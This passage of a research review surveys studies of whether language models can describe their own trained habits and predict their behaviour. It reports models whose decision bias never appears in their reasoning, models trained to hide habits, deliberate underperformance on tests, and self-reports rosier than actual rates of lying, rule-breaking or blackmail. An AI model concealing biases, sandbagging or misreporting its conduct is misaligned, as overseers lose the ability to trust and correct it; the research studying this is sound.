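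Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce an accurate self-description. In one task, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. They then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how it thought it had been trained to choose between lotteries, and how it would rate itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). In two other tasks, they trained models either to write insecure code or to get a user to say a particular word without saying it themselves.

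The researchers left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights, W. With the adapter, the output becomes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

A and B are the trainable matrices, α sets the strength of the adapter, and r, its rank, limits how complex the change can be. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column, so Ax is one number and the adapter can only add a multiple of the fixed vector B. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix W contains 16 million numbers, while its rank-1 adapter contains only 8,000.

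Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in one layer was almost as effective as a much larger one spread over all layers. They also tried replacing the adapter with a single vector added to the model's internal activity. The table shows how often the models' answers counted as accurate self-descriptions.

| Planted habit | Large adapter | Rank-1 adapter | Single vector |
|---|---|---|---|
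| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that one vector recovers nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect on behaviour, but their published scores cover only the self-descriptions. The vectors from the lottery and code tasks pointed in largely unrelated directions. Lottery vectors produced accurate descriptions of insecure coding in only about 20% of answers, and code vectors did so for risk-taking in about 10%. The vectors therefore do not seem to switch on the model's general ability to describe itself.

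A vector that pushes a model towards risk could simply make it answer "risk" when the question offers "risk" or "safety". Asking the model about a cautious person or a different language model would help test this, but Bozoukov and colleagues did not run this control.

The same doubt applies to broader traits. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models behave harmfully even on subjects the data doesn't cover. The resulting models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model rated itself, and the ratings fell again after further training reversed the change. The ratings were informative because they rose and fell with the models' harmful behaviour. But a model that has learned to talk like a villain might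 call itself harmful as part of the imitation.

### A loan bias that the reasoning never mentions

A 2025 blog post, *Do models say what they learn?*, describes a planted habit that did not appear in the model's written reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on loan applications that listed age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model produced several answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A decision scored well if it approved a Canadian or rejected an American. The model had to write out its reasoning before deciding, but it could write anything there.

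After training, about 99.5% of the model's decisions on 2,000 new applications followed nationality. It used the words "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly when restating the application. It never gave nationality as a factor in a decision.

The bias appeared in how the model judged the other details of an application. One applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. When the applicant was Canadian, the model called this a minor concern, but when an otherwise identical applicant was American, it saw a relatively high risk of default. The researchers then took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning had not mentioned nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the bias mostly affected decisions through reasoning that did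 not mention nationality. When the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, 37% of the decisions stayed the same.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, so if the model never cites nationality as a reason, training cannot reward it for doing so. The researchers found some support for this when they planted other biases, such as favouring a certain level of education. The model tended to cite the attribute slightly more often after training if citing it had correlated with correct decisions beforehand, and slightly less often if citing it had correlated with incorrect ones.

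The study shows that a model can fail to disclose a bias that controls its decisions. It does not show whether the model could describe the bias if asked, because the researchers read only the model's reasoning for each decision and never asked it in a new conversation which applicants it favoured. Qwen2.5-7B's earlier training may also have made it less likely to cite nationality as grounds for refusing a loan.

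### Procedures the models could not explain

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) reports a test that did use direct questions. In its clearest task, a model sees one table that gives a number for each of several Greek letters and another that gives a colour for each number. The model receives two letters and must subtract one letter's number from the other's, then name the colour listed for the result. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the answer is the colour listed for 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, and both tables change every time, so the model has to learn this step from examples.

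The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to answer without writing out any reasoning. They also trained the models to sort numbers, solve chess puzzles and play a new board game in which a piece can capture only from certain squares. They then asked the models to justify their answers and, for every task except chess, to explain the rules in a separate conversation.

The models got better at every task, but sorting was the only one they could explain, and not reliably. They generally made up incorrect explanations for the others. In a version of the table task that used addition instead of subtraction, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training.

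Letting the models reason in writing did not solve the problem. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach both models the board game, with no limit on written reasoning. Both learned to play, but neither learned to state the correct rules, and gpt-oss-20b repeatedly wrote that it did not know them.

Some of these failures may be due more to the training than to a lack of self-knowledge, because the models learned their tasks very narrowly. A model that could sort a list was notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted one. After long training on chess, a model tended to answer any question about chess with a move, so its failure to explain a move could reflect a general loss of the ability to discuss the game.

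### Ingredients a model avoids but does not name

A trained habit can also interfere with a model's description of it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned from examples that used substitutes, and another through reinforcement learning that rewarded leaving the ingredients out. When asked what it would personally put in a dish, the untrained model avoided all five ingredients 4% of the time, compared with about 90% for the trained versions.

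Agarwal then asked each version to name ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. The untrained model, which had no such habit, named an average of 0.48 of the five. The version trained on examples named 0.16, and the one trained by reward named 0.07.

The trained models had largely stopped naming these ingredients in any context. When asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional dish, the untrained model named at least one of the five 93% of the time, compared with 36% after training on examples and 14% after training by reward. A model that rarely writes "garlic" cannot easily say that it avoids garlic. In the lottery task, by contrast, a habit that carried over into the model's description of itself would make that description correct. Replacing each ingredient with a code letter, like the neutral labels in the invented bet, might reveal information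 that the habit suppresses.

Agarwal argues that the models only have trouble listing the ingredients on request, because a model asked what it would use predicted the contents of its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have given 77.4%. But the recipes in that test left out garlic only 19% of the time, which cannot be true of a model that usually avoids all five ingredients. The 87.8% figure seems to come from a model without the planted habit, so it is poor evidence that the trained models knew about their habits.

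### What separates the successes from the failures

| Planted habit | Model | Training | Where researchers looked for a description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Examples | A number for each named attribute | Correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 |
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | Examples | A choice of "risk" or "safety", or a position on a scale | 100% accurate |
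| Approving Canadians | Qwen2.5-7B | Reward | The reasoning behind each decision | Never stated |
| Subtracting two numbers | Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b | Examples | An explanation in the model's own words | Generally wrong |
| Avoiding five ingredients | Llama 3.1 8B | Examples or reward | A list in the model's own words | Fewer than 0.2 of 5 named |

Model size does not explain the pattern well. Gemma 2 9B described its preference for risk perfectly, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large, could not explain subtraction. GPT-4o mini reported its weights about as well as GPT-4o. But all the failures come from fairly small models, so a larger model might succeed.

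The training method cannot be the whole explanation either. The models that described their habits had learned from examples, but so had the models that could not explain subtraction. In Agarwal's experiment, which compared training by examples and by reward on the same habit, models rarely reported the habit after either. Reporting was somewhat lower after training by reward, probably because the reward penalised any mention of a banned ingredient.

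A more promising explanation is that some habits fit a familiar type that already has a name. One reader suggested in a comment on the loan study that a model probably has internal activity that represents unsafe code before fine-tuning, and that training on insecure code only leaves this activity switched on. The model probably has no equally simple activity for favouring Canadians. The same reasoning fits risk-taking and harmfulness, since people write a lot about gamblers and villains. It fits the random weights less well, because no familiar type of person has 500 arbitrary preferences about condos, refrigerators and other goods.

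The wording of the questions may explain that exception. Plunkett and colleagues named every attribute and asked for a number, so the models did not have to discover that ceiling height mattered. The lottery questions also supplied the relevant idea, whereas a model explaining the table task had to come up with subtraction unprompted and describe how it fitted into a series of steps. Researchers could test this by asking the table model whether it adds, subtracts or multiplies, and by asking the loan model to rate how much weight it gives to nationality. If the trained models did much better than untrained ones, the earlier failures would mostly reflect how hard it is to put a habit into words without help.

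### Training a model to describe its habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own habits. They made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter on all the copies, so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would describe its own habit when asked general questions about its unusual characteristics. A second round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones. Finally, they tested whether the same adapter could make new copies describe habits that were not in its training.

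Without an adapter, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights each correctly described their planted habits in fewer than 10% of answers. With one, the rate rose to 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest. The adapter had not been trained on these habits, but it had been trained on others in the same categories.

AuditBench, a harder test, consists of 56 models that have worrying habits, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country's interests, and were then trained not to admit them. Another AI model investigates each one and makes ten guesses about its habit. When the investigator could use the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description of their habit.

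Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out an ability the models already had. In Qwen3-14B, adding a fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. In a copy trained to attach safety warnings to its sentences, activity partway through processing favoured words related to the habit even without the adapter, but this signal faded before it could affect the output.

These results show that a model's failure to describe a habit is weak evidence that the model lacks information about it. The model may still be unable to use that information without help. The adapter learned from hundreds of correct answers how to turn the traces left by fine-tuning into descriptions, and without the adapter, the models rarely described their habits accurately. Shenoy and colleagues tried to stop the adapter from relying on incidental traces, for instance by removing explicit statements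 of a rule from some training examples. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense of privileged access.

The adapter also makes models report habits they do not have. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests and to comparable models that do not. The underperforming models mentioned some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, and the comparison models did so in 15.8%. If someone thought there was a 10% chance that a model was deliberately underperforming, one such answer would raise that estimate to only about 19%.

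*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the method on seven planted habits in Qwen3-14B, most of which appeared only under particular conditions. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100% for some habits to zero for others. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of the answers described a habit the model did not have.

The researchers' own method, which trains a separate adapter for each model, detected all seven habits with about half as many false reports. It compares the model's activity on its fine-tuning data with its activity on neutral text, then pushes the model towards the difference while it learns to answer questions about itself. This could help a developer check what a model has learned, but it is even weaker evidence of unaided self-report, because the researchers give the model a signal of the habit they want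 it to describe.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter can reveal a habit that was present before they made the fine-tuned copies, which is closer to the situation with ordinary models. They used two habits that the models never described without an adapter. With one, the models described the habits in 22% and 26% of answers when the habits were planted after the adapter was trained, but in 8% and 10% when they were already in the starting model. The adapter may therefore work partly by detecting what has changed since the starting model, which would make it less useful for finding a bias that arose in ordinary training.

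## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider does

A model that says "I sometimes give in when users push back" is probably right, because most AI assistants do. General knowledge of AI assistants could therefore be enough to produce an accurate self-report. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving models random preferences, but researchers need another way to rule it out for habits that arose in ordinary training.

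The argument for ruling it out has three premises:

1. A self-description is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model would have been less likely to give it had it been false.
2. A model that relies on general knowledge of AI assistants gives the same description whether or not it is true of that model.
3. Assistants resemble one another, so general knowledge is often enough to get the description right.

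A correct self-description is therefore good evidence only if it is more accurate than general knowledge would have made it. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to people by comparing them with observers. A model that knows that assistants give in, and that it is an assistant, does know something about itself, but so does anyone else who knows what an assistant is.

A model that predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider who knows only about AI assistants in general would show some self-knowledge, but to show privileged access it would have to beat an outsider with the same evidence as the model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets this stricter requirement and applies it to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature was high or low. Sentences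 written at a high temperature tend to look odd, so another model that sees the same prompt and sentence might judge just as well.

A tie between the model and the outsider is harder to interpret, because if all models behave alike, even a model with perfect self-knowledge can't predict itself better than an outsider who makes a good guess about models in general.

### Predicting the second letter of an answer

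Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reported the best-known evidence that models can predict themselves better than an outsider does. They asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it were given a prompt such as "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. In a separate conversation, they gave it that prompt. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They also asked models to predict whether their answer would be an even number, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

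The models predicted their own behaviour poorly before fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on the same kinds of question about new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Since each model was better at predicting itself, the advantage can't come from one of them being better at the task. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

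The self-trained models also had information that their training examples did not contain. The examples gave only the model's most likely answer to each prompt, not how likely it was. Yet on one task, Llama's predicted probabilities for the second letter differed from the true frequencies by an average of 8.7 points, while the outsider's differed by 21.3.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour does. After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about what the model would do. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old answers.

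The ability was limited. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply, models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. Training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out the start of its answer and then reading off the relevant property. This would explain the failures, since a whole film review is too long to work out internally.

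The advantage also disappeared on the more practical question of whether the model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### Comparing a model with its closest relatives

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this alone could make it better at predicting itself than an outsider is. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open models without training any of them to predict itself. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

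One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the model questions, such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

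Models were accurate by both measures, so they understood the questions. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's answers followed the probabilities of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones. But they followed the model's own probabilities no more closely than similarity predicted. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a text, gave the same result, even for random sequences of words with no correct continuation.

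This way of controlling for similarity could miss even perfect introspection. If a model reported its own probabilities perfectly, its answers would have a correlation of 1 with those probabilities. If a relative's probabilities had a correlation of 0.9 with the model's, the answers would have a correlation of 0.9 with the relative's too. Similarity would predict both figures exactly, so the analysis would find no extra effect for the model itself. The weak correlations between answers and probabilities are better evidence against introspection. In the grammar experiment, none was above 0.25, even within one model, and the average between unrelated models was only about 0.03 lower than the average within a model.

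Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage for self-prediction because they fine-tuned their models for the task and did not control for similarity between models. A model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an interpretation that fits both results. Models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to the concepts it has learned, but this does not show that a model is aware of how it processes anything. A person asked to guess how a sibling would finish a sentence might finish it themselves, and the guess would be most accurate if the sibling thought exactly as they do.

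### Later tests of the advantage

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) looked for the advantage in models without special training. The tasks included predicting an early word of a reply, forecasting a verdict on an ethical dilemma, identifying which of several similar prompts had produced a text, and writing clues for a fresh copy of the model to guess a word from. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021), which suggests the advantage does not depend on fine-tuning. However, the researchers did not match the outsiders for similarity, so Song and colleagues' explanation still applies.

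In the dilemma task, a model gave an immediate verdict as a pair of probabilities and also forecast the verdict it would reach after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its eventual verdicts than its immediate verdicts were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour. But a general belief about how careful thought changes people's verdicts could produce the same result.

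Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested models' explanations instead of their self-predictions. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A different model then predicted what the first would conclude about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score, like the lift in Ackerman's Second Chance Game, is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produced. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

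Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, which reduced the gain by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so an outsider's explanation gave nearly nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining difference is consistent across families and may reflect self-knowledge. But they excluded other models from the same family, whose explanations are the most likely to work as well as the model's own.

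Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage when they tested predictions about unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a program in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers changed two labels in the program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. One version of each model learned from experiments on itself, and another learned from experiments on the other model. For both models, the outsider predicted the effects as well as the model itself did. These models are small, but unlike those in Song's study they were trained on the task, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the tie.

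### Predicting rates of behaviour in nine evaluations

People who ask a model about itself usually want to know how often it would lie under pressure or in which situations it would break a rule, rather than the second letter of its next answer. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested whether models can predict such rates.

The nine evaluations cover demographic bias, giving in to a user who disagrees, accuracy on exam questions, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, using forbidden tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, passing a customer to a human agent, lying under pressure, and seriously harmful acts such as blackmail. The researchers tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning and counted these as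 separate models, which brings the total to twelve.

Each evaluation measures how often a behaviour occurs in each of many conditions. For every model, the researchers compared fifteen methods of predicting these rates. In some, they asked the model itself in different ways. In others, they asked it about AI agents in general, asked another model, observed the model in invented scenarios like those in the evaluation, or used only other models' behaviour. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which reflects how well it identifies the conditions where a behaviour is more common. A method can score well even if its predictions are too high or too low overall.

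In the evaluation of giving in, for example, each condition is an exam subject, such as a branch of law or physics. Llama 3.3 70B answered 20 questions per subject, and a simulated user then insisted on a different option. The measured rate is the share of its correct answers that Llama abandoned.

When asked how often it would give in on each subject, Llama said 0% every time. Because the answer was the same for every subject, it didn't show where Llama gives in most, so it scored zero. When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions and asked it to predict its behaviour on each one, the correlation rose to 0.20. But the average rate at which other models gave in, which requires no answers from Llama, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's rates.

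With only 20 questions per subject, chance has a large effect on the measured rates, and even a perfect predictor would fall short of a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation such a predictor could expect. It is the square root of the correlation between two separate measurements of the same rates. If that correlation were 0.64, for example, the ceiling would be 0.80, and a method that scored 0.24 would reach 30% of it. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation for which two measurements would have a correlation below 0.5.

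They also guarded against choosing methods that happened to suit the data. They selected the wording of each question on one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored everything once on a separate test set. Of the 13 expectations, nine held, one held in part and three failed.

The table gives the average correlations on the test set.

| What the predictor has | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Outsider |
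|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| Other models' measured rates | Not tested | Not tested | 0.53 (their average, with no questions asked) |

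More information improved the models' predictions of their own behaviour. Given the exact items, however, they predicted no better when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general. The difference of about 0.03 in favour of the general question is within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 also made better predictions from a model's record than the model itself did. Because Claude may simply be better at reading records, the researchers had six models read their own records and each other's. The average correlation was 0.24 when models read their own records and 0.25 when they read the others'.

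Two of the outsiders' figures make self-prediction look worse than it is. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors and would help even if no model knew more than another. The 0.53 uses real measurements from the test conditions, which the model being asked did not have. The researchers use that figure to work out how much behaviour models share, not as a standard that self-prediction has to meet.

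A fairer test compares single models by checking each model's answers about itself against the behaviour of every model. The answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. This 0.02 advantage is the most direct evidence that the answers were not specific to the model giving them. The advantage had been larger for exam accuracy and forbidden tools on the earlier set of conditions, but the expectation that this pattern would hold was one of the three that failed on the test set.

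### How much there was to know

Such a small advantage would be uninformative if the models had all behaved alike. To check, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's rates was specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r were 0.60 and c were 0.80, the share would be 1 − 0.5625, or about 44%.

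The share was about 4% for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, so the lack of a self-advantage there is weak evidence against self-knowledge. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 97%, so a model with self-knowledge could have shown an advantage. But that evaluation has only seven test conditions, and the models saw only the start of each long conversation, so a poor prediction could reflect a failure to foresee how the conversation would develop rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

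One result suggests a little model-specific information. Partial correlation can show whether a model's answers help predict its behaviour beyond what the average behaviour of other models predicts. When models saw only a description, the partial correlation was 0.04 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.14), so their answers added nothing detectable. When they saw the exact items, it was 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20), mostly because of the evaluations of demographic bias and giving in. This may reflect self-knowledge, but it could also reflect general insight into the items that the other models' average behaviour did not capture.

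### The favourable shift

Models predicted better-looking results when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models that saw only a description predicted scores 7 points higher for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed in advance.

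Part of the shift seems to come from how models understand the question. They often state a policy, such as "I would not", and give 0% when asked what they would do, but estimate a frequency when asked about agents in general. In tests on the earlier set of conditions, with the exact items in view, models gave exactly 0% for themselves and a nonzero figure for agents in general on 27% of items. They did the reverse on 3%.

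Describing the bad behaviour more explicitly could make a model's denial stronger. On average, one Gemini model predicted that it would choose the overvalued wrong answers 75% of the time. Its prediction fell to zero when the description stated that choosing them meant giving a wrong answer for points.

The researchers tested whether models knew their rates but declined to state them, using a survey method for embarrassing questions. A model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many it would engage in, without identifying which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate. These estimates did not correlate with the models' actual behaviour. Reluctance to admit a rate therefore does not seem to be the main problem, although some models gave more informative answers when the researchers reworded the question.

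A model's claim that "I would never do that" is poor reassurance for someone deciding whether to trust it. The general question gets answers that are equally accurate and less flattering. The general question also appeared to do better when models had only a description, 0.16 against 0.04, but that lead is less dependable because it disappeared when the researchers rewrote the description so that "you" did not appear before the final question.

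### Whether frontier models know themselves better

The frontier models did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller models did. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models. With the exact items, the correlations were 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict themselves from the exact items, but it helped at least as much when the question was about AI agents in general.

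This is only weak evidence that scale makes no difference, because the 95% interval for the 0.02 runs from −0.12 to 0.17, which includes a worthwhile improvement. Across all twelve entries, models that did better on exam questions tended to give more accurate self-reports (correlation 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

Safe behaviour also limits what the test can measure. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any test condition, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 committed any of the seriously harmful acts. When a model's rate is zero in every condition, there are no differences to predict and an answer of 0% is correct, so the method can't distinguish a model that knows it is safe from one that would have said so anyway. The researchers also could not check whether these models recognised the evaluations as tests and behaved better than usual.

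### Training a model on its own record

If a model lacks information about its own rates, training might supply it. The researchers fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The records showed how much more often the model endorsed a statement when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". This gap varies a lot between models, so general knowledge doesn't help much in predicting it.

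After fine-tuning, all four models were better at predicting their own gaps on new topics. Llama 3.3 70B's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But fine-tuning also changed the gaps themselves, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma 4 31B. A model can therefore learn the record of its earlier behaviour perfectly and still mispredict its current behaviour. Training it again on its new behaviour could change that behaviour again.

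After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 respectively. The other three models' predictions matched their new behaviour at least as well as their old behaviour, so training does not always leave a model's self-predictions out of date.

None of the training brought a broad improvement across evaluations. Gemma became better at reporting its demographic bias, with its correlation rising by 0.41. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the average of other models' behaviour became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12. That leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. Its self-reports did not improve on exam accuracy or on giving in.

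### How both results can hold

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its reply to a single prompt, while *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether a model could predict how often it does something across many situations. To see whether improving the first ability improves the second, *Strangers to Themselves* repeated Binder's kind of training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. The correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19, and with the exact items it rose from 0.45 to 0.50. The other three models also got better at predicting single replies but did not clearly get better at predicting their rates.

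*Strangers to Themselves* offers a hypothesis about why, and says that nobody has yet tested it inside a model. While a model reads a prompt, it is already computing the start of its reply, and training can teach it to report a feature of that computation. It never computes how often it gives in across all physics questions, because that rate only emerges from many separate conversations. Training can teach it a number for each type of situation, but it has nothing from which to work out the number for a new type.

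The difference between single replies and rates can't explain everything. Models that saw the exact items predicted their behaviour on one item at a time, and the researchers averaged the results. These models could have tried out their reply to each item, yet they showed almost no self-advantage. But predicting whether it will give in requires a model to work out its first answer, imagine the user's objection and then work out its second answer. Binder and colleagues' models had no self-advantage on that kind of question either, even after training. The positive result comes from short replies with arbitrary details, such as which country a model names. An outsider can't learn these details from general patterns, and the model can produce them in a single step.

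A further experiment suggests how a model could predict itself well without knowing which behaviour is its own. Six models saw exam questions and predicted how well a named model would do on them. Their predictions about other models correlated at 0.21 with those models' results, but at 0.28 with the results of the model making the prediction. Each model's own grasp of the questions apparently influenced its predictions, whichever model they were about. These figures are only suggestive, because they come from the earlier set of conditions, where the self-advantage was larger than on the test set. If the same happened in Binder and colleagues' experiment, each model would have had an advantage whenever the right answer depended on its own processing.

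Researchers could help settle this by training a copy of Llama on Binder's task. The copy would differ from Llama only in its random seed. If it predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, Llama's advantage would come from resembling the target. If Llama still did better on prompts where the two gave different answers, similarity could not explain the advantage, and the case for privileged access to single replies would be much stronger.

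## When stated preferences and traits match choices

A model's description of itself can be useful even if an outsider could have written it. Someone choosing a model to advise customers may only need to know whether its stated preferences and character match its later behaviour.

### Where the distinction comes from

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices show they prefer. Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference in the 1930s and 1940s to study consumers without relying on their accounts of what they want. If a shopper who could afford either coffee or tea buys tea, the purchase reveals a preference for tea.

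A hypothetical choice is weaker evidence of a preference than a real one. Someone who says they would give $50 to a charity can look generous without giving anything, and people often name larger sums in surveys than they pay when the money is real. Economists therefore try to give people an incentive to answer truthfully. For example, they may ask for many choices and then carry out one at random, so that any answer could have real consequences.

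People can also misstate their preferences because they find them hard to put into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively by making choices than by writing a description, and often did not recognise which method worked better for them.

Giving a language model a stake in its choice is harder, since it has no money to lose. Many studies therefore call a choice "revealed" if the model makes it in a concrete scenario, even if the choice has no consequences. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about 23 general principles, each in ten wordings, and then gave them specific cases. If a model endorses a principle in 90% of the wordings and follows it in 50% of the cases, its deviation is 0.40. The average deviation was about 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

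Some of these deviations are not contradictions. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of the cases was a driverless car that could save five pedestrians by hitting two other people. A model can consistently accept the first trade and reject the second. Another question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The model then had to play Peter, who earns $80,000 and must choose between Veronica and Flora. Neither answer shows what the model itself prefers. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, also objects to assigning the model a human character.

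### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Even with better questions, the measured gap depends heavily on which answers a model may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They got the stated ranking by asking each model which of two values it put first, and the revealed ranking from its decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

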